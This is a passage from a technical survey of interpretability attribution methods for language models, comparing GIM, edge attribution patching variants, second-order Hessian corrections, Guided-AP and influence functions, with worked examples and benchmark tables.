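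A real softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, and two positions rarely carry identical information. Edin and colleagues therefore proved that if all positions with weights above a threshold ε have equal slopes, the gradient for any of their logits is at most ε*sⱼ* times the sum of |*gⱼ* − *gₖ*| over the positions below the threshold. Attention logits of (10, 10, 0) give almost exactly the weights in the example, and the gradient for the first logit is 0.000011.

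### Three changes to the backward pass

GIM runs the model normally and changes three steps of the backward pass. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, like ordinary attribution patching.

The first change addresses self-repair in the softmax. A softmax with temperature *T* divides every logit by *T* before computing the weights, so a higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly. GIM uses *T* = 2, but only to compute the gradient. Positions with small weights then contribute more to it, and since their values usually differ from those of the dominant positions, the terms no longer cancel. For logits of (10, 10, 0), the third weight rises from 0.00002 to 0.0034. With these weights, the formula gives a gradient of 0.0017, about 150 times as large as before.

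The flattened gradients are still too small in the example. Lowering both large logits to 0 would reduce the output by 0.33, but the standard gradients predict a total reduction of 0.0002 and the flattened ones predict 0.03. The temperature gives the two positions larger scores, but the derivation doesn't ensure that those scores are the right size.

The second change treats the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant, which leaves out the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found. Nanda had suggested the same change for attribution patching, and it has the same drawback here for patches that only reduce the norm of the residual stream.

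The third change corrects an overestimate. When both factors of a product depend on the same quantity, the gradient counts the product twice. Suppose that *X* = 3 produces a query *Q* = 4*X* = 12 and a key *K* = 5*X* = 15, whose product is 180. Setting *X* to zero removes all 180. The slope is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so the first-order estimate is 3 × 120 = 360. GIM halves such gradients, which reduces the estimate to 180. It does this where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and where gates in MLP layers multiply two signals.

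The product is 20*X*², so the excess of 180 is the own-curvature term of *X*. If separate components supplied the query and the key, the same excess would be a cross term, as in the AND gate. GIM thus raises scores that are too low in OR structures and lowers scores that are too high in AND structures.

Halving is exact only in special cases. If a component feeds the query but not the key, removing it still changes the product by 180. The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, but GIM predicts 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse when a component contributes unequally to the two factors. The accuracy of halving also depends on the baseline. If a patch changes *X* from 3 to 2 instead of 0, the product falls by 100, but the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved one is 60.

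### Averaged and altered gradients for edges

Edin and colleagues applied GIM mainly to edges, in order to find *circuits*, small sets of connections that carry out a task. It builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed and colleagues. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, EAP multiplies the change in *u*'s output between two prompts by the gradient with respect to *v*'s input:

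$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u'-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_v}.$$

Here *z_u* and *z_u′* are the outputs of *u* on the two prompts, and *h_v* is the input to *v*. One backward pass scores all the edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and GPT-2 XL has more than 2.2 million.

To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from the other prompt. The circuit is *faithful* if the model still behaves as before. A common score is 0 if the circuit performs no better than the full model on the other prompt and 1 if it matches the full model on the original prompt. Because this test replaces the values of many edges at once, it can expose errors that single patches don't.

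*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts, and found that five blends were enough. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, whose gradient isn't zero on the blends. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits built by actually patching each edge were sometimes better than both.

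Averaging along a path also partly protects against self-repair, because all the components change together as the prompts blend. In the attention example, if both large logits fall steadily from 10 to 0, the averaged gradients attribute half of the true drop of 0.33 to each. This is the same equal split that integrated gradients gave for the OR gate.

Many steps on a straight path can still fall in flat regions. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that one edge's gradients were near zero along the first and last fifths of the path. EAP-GP chooses each step by following the gradient that brings the model's output closest to its output on the other prompt. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that kept only 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges. The two tasks were completing a sentence with the right name and completing a range of years with a later year.

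| Method | Names: faithfulness | Names: seconds | Years: faithfulness | Years: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 | 96.3% | 11.7 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 | 97.6% | 44.3 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 | 99.8% | 210.7 |

The gain on names is large, but EAP-GP took almost five times as long as EAP-IG. Using more than five steps sometimes made its circuits worse, which suggests that extra steps don't simply bring it closer to a correct answer.

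Like GIM, relevance patching (RelP) changes the gradient rules instead of averaging. It freezes the layer-normalization factor, replaces the curve of each activation function with a constant multiplier, and halves gradients at MLP gates in models that have them. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025) measured how well its scores correlated with real activation patches on the name task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, it fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. In Qwen2-7B, RelP raised the correlation for all three kinds of component tested, but none of the correlations exceeded 0.63.

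RelP makes two of the same changes as GIM, but it is evaluated against the exact effect of patching one component. Its results suggest that part of GIM's advantage may come from estimating single effects better, rather than from accounting for interactions. RelP has no special rule for attention, so it doesn't correct the cancellation in the softmax.

### Circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

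Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) test these methods on the same four tasks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB): completing sentences with names, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and answering easy and hard sets of school science questions. They build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plot faithfulness against size.

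They summarize this curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components that work against the right answer can outperform the full model. Edin and colleagues reported these CPR results:

| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG | Real edge patches | GIM |
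|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 2.24 |
| Names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | – | 3.54 |
| Names | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | – | 2.54 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.99 | – | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 2.47 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 1.49 | 1.64 | – | 2.52 |
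| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 1.05 | – | 1.65 |
| Science, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 1.08 | 1.53 | – | 2.36 |
| Science, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.80 | 1.04 | – | 1.39 |
| Science, hard | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.98 | – | 1.65 |
| Average | | 0.93 | 1.56 | – | 2.13 |

GIM had the best result in every row except the first. The scores in the real-patch column contain no approximation error, yet GIM and even EAP-IG did better on both Qwen tasks. Measuring each edge's separate effect exactly is evidently not the best way to choose a set of edges, as one would expect if the edges interact.

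On CMD, however, GIM tied with EAP-IG at an average of 0.07, and plain EAP was close behind at 0.08. For Llama on multiple choice, GIM did worse than EAP, with a distance of 0.21 against 0.09. CPR ranks edges by their signed scores, which selects those that help the right answer, while CMD ranks them by absolute size. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones. They also object that CMD penalizes a method for correctly identifying harmful edges, since adding these to a small circuit lowers its performance.

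That objection is reasonable, but CPR has its own bias. A value of 3.54 means that the circuits preferred the right answer, on average, three and a half times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits do the task well but don't reproduce the model accurately. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that support a behavior and CMD for explaining the whole computation. GIM has a clear advantage only for the first purpose.

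### Scoring words, and which change matters most

The same backward pass can score the words of a prompt. Edin and colleagues tested this on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and on six datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. They replaced words with blanks, starting with either the highest-scored or the lowest-scored ones. *Comprehensiveness* is the average drop in output when the highest-scored words are replaced first, and should be large. *Sufficiency* is the drop when the lowest-scored words are replaced first, and should be small.

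GIM did much better than gradient times input in nearly every case. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, its comprehensiveness was 0.69, compared with 0.18 for gradient times input and 0.20 for integrated gradients. The closest competitor was AttnLRP, an earlier method that also alters the gradient rules. GIM takes its halving rule from AttnLRP. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset for which both have results, GIM had higher comprehensiveness in 17 and AttnLRP in 9, while GIM had better sufficiency in 21 and AttnLRP in 5. Many differences were only a few hundredths.

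Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time in five of the models to find out which ones mattered. The results below are averages over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
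| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The temperature change, the only new one of the three and the one aimed at attention self-repair, made the least difference. Removing it lowered comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 combinations and raised it in 9. Removing the halving rule lowered comprehensiveness in all 30. Freezing normalization usually helped, but for Qwen-2.5 3B it lowered comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets.

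The changes also depend on one another. For Gemma-2 2B on the Wikipedia questions, ordinary gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.09. Adding only the temperature change left it at 0.09, adding only frozen normalization lowered it to 0.08, and adding only the halving rule raised it to 0.44. All three together raised it to 0.59. Edin and colleagues ran this study on words because circuits take much more computation, but they expect the results to carry over to circuits. If so, most of GIM's success on the benchmark comes from correcting products and normalization, and relatively little from correcting self-repair in the softmax.

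### How well the temperature change approximates joint removal

Edin and colleagues tested the scores more directly by comparing them with real joint interventions. To find cases that nearly met the conditions of their proof, they took the attention patterns with the most influential 1% of weights, kept those with at least two weights above 0.01, and required the slopes *g* of those weights to be nearly equal. Every input contained such cases, and the average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset.

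In each case, they removed the two largest attention logits, first separately and then together. For Llama-3.2 1B on fact checking, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is direct evidence of an OR-like interaction. Gradients with the higher temperature matched the joint effect better than ordinary gradients did. Other models and datasets gave similar results. But this test covers only cases selected for self-repair, so it doesn't measure how much the higher temperature distorts scores where attention logits don't compensate for each other's removal.

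Edin and colleagues chose to use a temperature after trying several techniques, because it best approximated joint removal while giving faithful explanations. They set *T* to 2 based on tests with Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets for which they later reported results. The best temperature varied by model and dataset, and very high temperatures made the results worse.

A joint estimate can also be wrong for some patches. Patching a query changes all the attention logits at its position, so their joint effect matters. But patching one key changes only that key's logit at each later position, so if another position holds the same information, the true effect may be close to zero. Edin and colleagues assume that a patch always affects all the interacting logits, which they call a naive assumption. It could make GIM worse at predicting the effects of single patches.

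GIM still returns one number per edge, so, as with integrated gradients, the scores don't show whether two important edges are backups for each other or both necessary. To find out, a researcher has to patch each edge separately and then both together, and GIM doesn't identify which pairs are worth testing.

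## Correcting attribution patching with second derivatives and with exact measurements

GIM moves its scores toward the effect of removing several components together. Zhang and Wang keep attribution patching's original aim of predicting the effect of patching one component alone, and add the second-order term that the linear approximation omits. With Minxing Zheng, they later developed Guided-AP, which actually patches a few components and uses the errors in their estimated effects to correct the estimates for the other components.

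### The error of a single patch

Write *M*(*a*) for the output measure, here the log probability of the correct next token, as a function of one component's activation *a*. A patch changes *a* to *a* + δ, and the Taylor expansion gives

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta+\Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate, the second is the component's own-curvature term, and Φ is the remainder. If *H* changes at a rate of at most *L*₃ along the patch, the remainder is at most *L*₃‖δ‖³/6. Halving the patch divides the own-curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

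Zhang and Wang tested this limit by estimating *L*₃ from three points on each patch. The limit held for 82% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because the Hessian may change fastest somewhere other than the three points they used.

### Local and downstream curvature

A neuron applies an activation function *f* to an incoming value *z*, so a patch to *z* passes through *f* before it reaches the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the curvature comes from how later layers respond, and that the curvature of *f* itself is not the main source of error. In three model families, the second derivative of the output measure with respect to *z* was 2 to 66 times larger than *f″*(*z*), and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using ½*f″*(*z*)δ² as a correction produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

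This is weak evidence about where the curvature comes from. With *h* = *f*(*z*) as the neuron's value, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=M'(h)\,f''(z)+M''(h)\,f'(z)^2 .$$

The first term is the local bend and the second is downstream curvature. But the local term includes *M′*(*h*), the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's value, which varies in size and sign across neurons. Leaving out this slope could eliminate the correlation even if every later layer were linear.

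Other results from the same experiments suggest that most of the error for neurons is local to the activation function. Patching a neuron before or after this function has the same real effect, because *f* turns the patched *z* into the patched *h*. But in Pythia-2.8B, the median error of attribution patching was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. The second-order correction lowered the first figure to 15.6% and barely changed the second. Scoring neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do, removes more of the error than the correction does and needs no second derivatives.

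The claim about downstream curvature is clearly right for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which enters the residual stream through a linear map, so all the curvature must come from later layers.

### One correction or several smaller ones

The correction uses a Hessian-vector product (HVP):

1. Compute the gradient of *M* with respect to *a*, keeping the calculation in memory so that it can be differentiated again.
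2. Multiply the gradient by δ and differentiate the result with respect to *a*. This gives *H*δ.
3. Multiply *H*δ by δ, halve it, and add it to the first-order estimate.

On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

The correction is exact for a patch of any size on the product 20*X*², which GIM's halving rule was meant to fix. When *X* falls from 3 to 2, for example, the correction changes the first-order estimate from −120 to the true −100, while halving gives −60.

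If the patch is too large, one correction isn't enough. In the earlier example of saturated attention, where the true effect was 1.76, adding the second-order term raised the estimate only to 0.04. The multi-step version, MS-HVP, divides the patch into *K* equal parts and computes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Bigl[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\Bigr],\qquad a_k=a+\frac kK\delta .$$

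Each of the *K* parts has a remainder of at most *L*₃‖δ‖³/(6*K*³), so the total remainder is at most *L*₃‖δ‖³/(6*K*²). In the attention example, five steps give 1.90 and ten give 1.79. Doubling the steps reduces the error from 0.14 to 0.03, slightly more than the expected factor of four.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to identify estimates that may be wrong. Their reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate:

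$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}.$$

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. A score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. The saturated attention weight has a score of 5, which correctly indicates that its estimate is unreliable, even though one correction doesn't fix it.

On Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. A threshold of 0.3 identified 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flagged had errors that large. The score worked much better after Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

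The proposed Screen–Flag–Fix procedure estimates every component's effect with attribution patching, flags components whose score exceeds a threshold, and corrects only those. On GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with a reported 28% of the computation. It is hard to see how this saves computation, because the score is a fraction whose numerator is twice the correction, so computing the score already involves computing the correction. The score could still help a researcher decide which components need several steps or a real patch.

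### Results on five model families

The main experiments used GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The models had three tasks: completing sentences with the right name, completing ranges of years, and recalling facts. For the name task, Zhang and Wang swapped names to make the second prompt. For the other two, they replaced one token with a random one.

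Their main measure is the *top-5 relative error*, which is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest real patching effects, divided by the range of the real effects. If the real effects range from −0.5 to 1.5 and the five estimates are off by 0.2 on average, the relative error is 10%.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | MS-HVP, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | Integrated Hessians | GIM |
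|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% | 10.15% | 54.71% |
| Names, Llama-3.1 8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – | – | 30.56% |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% | 22.22% | 34.07% |
| Years, GPT-2 small | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% | 37.25% | 41.35% |
| Facts, Gemma-2 2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% | 44.41% | 77.68% |
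| Facts, Llama-3.1 8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – | – | 71.35% |
| Facts, Gemma-2 9B | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | – | – | 89.50% |

The five-step correction removed more than 80% of the error on the name task in GPT-2 small and Llama. In four smaller models, a single step lowered the median error across all heads, including unimportant ones, by 72% to 90%. It also reduced the average error by more than half when the prompts differed in a meaningful way, as with "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum".

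On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error on names. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the large patches there, which make the remainder exceed the term being corrected. Three or more steps remove the overshoot, but even five leave most of the original error.

The results on factual recall are harder to explain. If the remaining error were a Taylor remainder, using five steps instead of one should divide its upper limit by 25, yet for Gemma-2 9B the error fell only from 56.97% to 56.93%. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along the same path and, given enough points, should also reach the exact effect of the patch, but on Gemma-2 2B it levels off at almost the same error as MS-HVP. Both methods have probably come close to the integral, so the rest of the error must have another source, which Zhang and Wang don't identify.

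For attention head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) of GPT-2 small, the correction recovered part of the effect that attribution patching missed. The head's real effect on the name task was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, low enough that a researcher might leave it out of the circuit. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the head's reliability score was 1.32. L4H11 helps detect that a name is repeated. In the circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* describes, this information passes through at least two more groups of heads before it affects the output, so the head's effect can become nonlinear at many points.

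With the correction, the 20 highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 small matched the real top 20 exactly, compared with a 95% match for uncorrected attribution patching. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed. The correction mainly helps with heads near the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit.

### Comparisons with other corrections

Zhang and Wang compared MS-HVP with integrated gradients on nine tasks, allowing each method ten backward passes per head. MS-HVP won two and tied seven. They also report that, for Pythia-410M on the names task, MS-HVP beat a 35-point version of integrated gradients that used 3.5 times as much computation. But the ten-point version in the table had an error of 17.26%, lower than both MS-HVP's error and the 35-point version's 18.47%, so the evidence supports a tie on that task.

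For Llama, running integrated gradients separately for each head would take an estimated 25 GPU-days per task. This is a reason to avoid that version of integrated gradients, but not to prefer MS-HVP, since one forward pass per head gives the exact answer.

Integrated Hessians did worse than MS-HVP on all nine tasks. Zhang and Wang attribute this to its weighting, which multiplies δᵀ*H*δ by ¼ instead of the required ½. The second-derivative term does have a weight of ¼, but the diagonal entry that Janizek and colleagues define also includes a term for the first derivative averaged along the path. For a quadratic function, this term equals the slope at the start times δ, plus another ¼δᵀ*H*δ, so the complete formula is exact. The poor result therefore seems to apply to a version of the method that omits the first-derivative term.

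They also tested their own implementation of AtP*. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with HVP. The AtP* result may not apply to the original method, because they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose "activation region" changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time.

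GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, although it had done very well at finding circuits. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different quantities. In a test on single patches, the correct score for each unit of an OR gate is zero. A circuit test replaces everything outside the circuit at once, so a method that scores both units zero will leave them out and the circuit will fail. Edin and colleagues write that the choice between a joint and a separate estimate depends on whether the intervention would change several interacting parts.

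This difference in purpose probably doesn't account for all of GIM's error. GIM's halving rule also halves correct estimates for components that feed only a query or only a key, and freezing layer normalization leaves out a rescaling that happens in a real patch. But in the 20-prompt comparison, which covered ordinary heads as well as the most important ones, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching (2.6% versus 4.4%).

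Zhang and Wang tested their method, MS-HVP, on six settings of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both circuit measures in five of them. On names in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.24, the same as Edin and colleagues reported for GIM. In the other five settings its CPR was lower than GIM's. For Qwen on multiple choice, MS-HVP scored 1.33 and GIM 2.47. MS-HVP's score there is still well above the 0.85 that Edin and colleagues list for real edge patches. If MS-HVP's only advantage were greater accuracy on single edges, it shouldn't do better than these exact measurements.

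### The cross terms that remain

The correction accounts only for each component's own curvature and omits the cross terms between components that are patched together. At the AND gate, each unit's own curvature is zero, so the corrected estimates are still a drop of 1 for each unit and 2 for the pair.

Zhang and Wang write that the number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure the cross terms grows with the square of the number of components. That is true if every pair needs its own product, but a single product can return one component's cross terms with all the others, so 144 products would cover the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Even one product per component is too many for the roughly 600,000 neurons in Gemma-2 9B.

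The own-curvature correction also requires one product per component. Each correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas an exact patch takes one forward pass, so correcting components one at a time uses more computation than measuring them exactly.

Zhang and Wang explain the method's speed on large models by saying that it processes all the components at once and then reads each one's share from a single product. But each share then includes cross terms:

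$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top(H\delta)_i=\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j .$$

At the AND gate, this version predicts a drop of ½ for each unit. The two estimates add up to the correct drop for removing both units, but each is now wrong for removing one. Unless the cross terms are small, the fast version therefore estimates a different quantity from the one the correction is defined to estimate.

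The cross terms don't appear to be small. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, the paper that introduces Guided-AP, reports the combined size of each head's cross terms relative to its own curvature in Qwen3-8B on the name task. The median ratio was 5.8 with 32 heads in the calculation and 77 with all 1,152.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured interactions in GPT-2 small with real patches on 1,000 pairs of prompts, so their results contain no approximation error. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names by 4.75, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 together lowered it by only 3.68, although the separate effects add up to 6.19. The other heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact,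 but push it toward the wrong one when the circuit is disabled.

They found both AND-like and OR-like pairs. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others, called S-inhibition heads, use that information to keep the name movers from copying that name. In all 36 pairs made of one head from each group, patching one head reduced the effect of patching the other. A backup head, L10H2, showed the opposite pattern, with its effect rising from 0.05 in the normal model to 0.31 after they patched the name movers. Neither result could be predicted from the effects of single patches, even if those were estimated perfectly.

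Interactions were much weaker when the two prompts were similar, for example when they differed only by a swap of two names. Zhang and Wang also used name swaps, so cross terms may matter less than usual in their name task.

### Learning the errors from a few real patches

In Guided-AP, an exact patch measures a component's real effect and so also gives the error of its first-order estimate. If other components have similar errors, one measurement can improve many estimates.

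Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that a few components account for most of the error (four heads account for 80% of it in GPT-2 small). They also found that the errors of different components on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, and that a component's error on one prompt resembles its error on other prompts for the same task.

For a single prompt, Guided-AP patches 256 neurons in each layer tested. It first sorts the neurons by the size of their first-order estimates, divides them into eight equal groups, and patches eight neurons from each group. It adds the median error of these 64 neurons to the estimate for every neuron it doesn't patch. It uses the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

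The natural alternative is to spend all the computing time on patching the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP had a lower average absolute error than this alternative in Gemma-2 9B, by 17% on names, 26% on facts and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The gains were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The sample had to be representative, because taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead gave worse results than making no shift in eight of nine settings.

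They also timed several methods on 30 sets of prompts per task in Gemma-2 9B, whose layers have 14,336 neurons each. The error here is the sum of the absolute errors in a layer divided by the sum of the absolute values of the real effects. The HVP methods and integrated gradients corrected 256 neurons and left the rest at their first-order estimates.

| Method | Names: error | Names: seconds per layer | Facts: error | Facts: seconds per layer | Agreement: error | Agreement: seconds per layer |
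|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Real patches to the largest | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 | 0.91% | 1.7 |
| AtP* ranking, then real patches | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 | 0.90% | 2.6 |
| HVP, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 | 1.03% | 18.8 |
| MS-HVP, five steps | 1.31% | 169.2 | 1.76% | 169.2 | 0.93% | 169.7 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.31% | 73.8 | 1.76% | 73.3 | 0.92% | 73.3 |
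| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 | 0.72% | 1.6 |
| Real patches to every neuron | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 | 0% | 69.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five-step MS-HVP took longer than exactly patching all 14,336. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Part of this gap comes from the implementation, which ran the products one at a time and the patches in batches of 16. But even with perfect batching, computing a separate product for each component has no clear use, because a real patch takes less computation and has no error.

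Guided-AP's gains are also small in absolute terms, since plain attribution patching was off by less than 2%. Both Guided-AP and the simple alternative found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP mostly improves the estimates of the many smaller effects.

### Reusing errors across prompts

Guided-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts. The researchers ran 1,600 real patches on 50 prompts, testing attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They averaged the errors for each head they had measured and added that average to the head's mean first-order estimate over 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this lowered the error in the estimated mean effects by 75% in Qwen3 and 79% in Qwen2.5, with no real patches on the new prompts and only 13% and 18% of the heads measured. Using the same patches directly as estimates of the mean effects gave 6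 to 15 times as much error.

The same procedure made the estimates for Qwen2.5 on names 52% worse. Adding a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. The researchers used the 1,600 patches on heads with large estimates on particular prompts, so the measured errors may not represent a head's usual error. On subject-verb agreement, they did not establish that the procedure improved the estimated mean effects for either model.

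They also used the learned errors to choose which heads to patch on new prompts. With 16 patches per prompt, this method did 20% worse on factual recall in Qwen3 than patching the heads with the largest estimates, and 29% worse on names in Qwen2.5. Learning the errors also takes computation. For an analysis of only 100 prompts, using all the available computation for real patches was better in every setting. Where the correction to mean effects helped, they estimated that it would take about 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the learning had used.

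The single-prompt version needs no earlier data, but how much time it saves depends on the accuracy required. It was 7.9 times faster than patching the largest estimates at bringing the error on names in Gemma-2 9B below 1%. On subject-verb agreement, 32 ordinary patches reached the same target in a third of the time. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.20%.

Like the second-order correction, Guided-AP estimates the effect of patching each component alone. Its developers warn that a low error in these estimates doesn't imply that a circuit will behave faithfully when many components are patched together.

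## Removing groups of training data: the 2019 test of influence functions

People often want to know how removing a whole group of training examples, such as everything from one source or one annotator, would affect a model. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang et al., 2019) compared the usual estimate, which sums the influence scores of the group's members, with the results of retraining models without the group. The sums were often much too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order.

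### The influence function for a group

Suppose that training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the total loss on *n* examples plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², that keeps the parameters small. To remove a group *W* gradually, give each member the weight 1 − *t* and let *t* rise from 0 to 1. At the minimum, the slope of the training objective is zero, so for every *t*

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)-t\sum_{i\in W}\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)+\lambda\theta_t=0 .$$

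Differentiating with respect to *t* at *t* = 0 gives the rate at which the parameters start to move:

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}\bigg|_{t=0}=H^{-1}\sum_{i\in W}g_i .$$

Here *gᵢ* is the gradient of the loss on example *i*, and *H* is the Hessian of the whole training objective with respect to the parameters. The influence function assumes that the parameters keep moving at this rate until *t* = 1. It then multiplies the shift by the slope of the target function *f*, the quantity whose change we want to explain:

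$$\mathcal I_f(W)=\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i\in W}g_i=\sum_{i\in W}\nabla f^\top H^{-1}g_i .$$

If *f* is the prediction or the loss on a test example, neither ∇*f* nor *H* depends on the group. Each training example therefore has a fixed score, and a group's estimated influence is the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, stress that this additivity comes from the approximation, not from retraining.

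Koh and colleagues also studied the self-loss, the total loss on the removed examples themselves, for which influence is not additive. The gradient of the self-loss is the sum of the removed examples' gradients, so the group's influence is that sum multiplied by *H*⁻¹ and then by the same sum again. This produces a cross term for every pair of examples, and each group needs its own calculation.

### The mean of 100 numbers

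An average is a very simple trained model. For 100 numbers, 20 ones and 80 zeros, the θ that minimizes the sum of ½(*xᵢ* − θ)² is the mean, 0.2. Each number adds 1 to the Hessian, so *H* = 100. At θ = 0.2, the gradient of each number's term is 0.2 − *xᵢ*, which is −0.8 for a one and 0.2 for a zero.

The mean of 20 ones and 80 zeros is 0.20. The influence estimate of how much the mean changes when the ones are removed is 20 × (−0.8)/100 = −0.16. Removing them actually leaves only zeros, so the mean falls by 0.20. The estimate is too small because it divides by the original 100 numbers. Dividing by the 80 that remain gives exactly −0.20.

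Measuring single removals exactly hardly helps. Removing a single 1 lowers the mean by 0.00808, and 20 times this is 0.162. The remaining 0.038 of the drop comes from interactions. Removing two 1s lowers the mean by 0.00016 more than the sum of their separate effects, because the first removal leaves fewer numbers in the mean, so the second changes it more. This extra drop is only 2% of a single effect, but the group contains 190 pairs, which together account for about four fifths of the 0.038.

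Koh and colleagues derived a similar correction for *m* identical copies of one example in a binary classifier such as logistic regression, when the target is a test prediction:

$$\text{effect}\approx\frac{\mathcal I_f(W)}{1-mc} .$$

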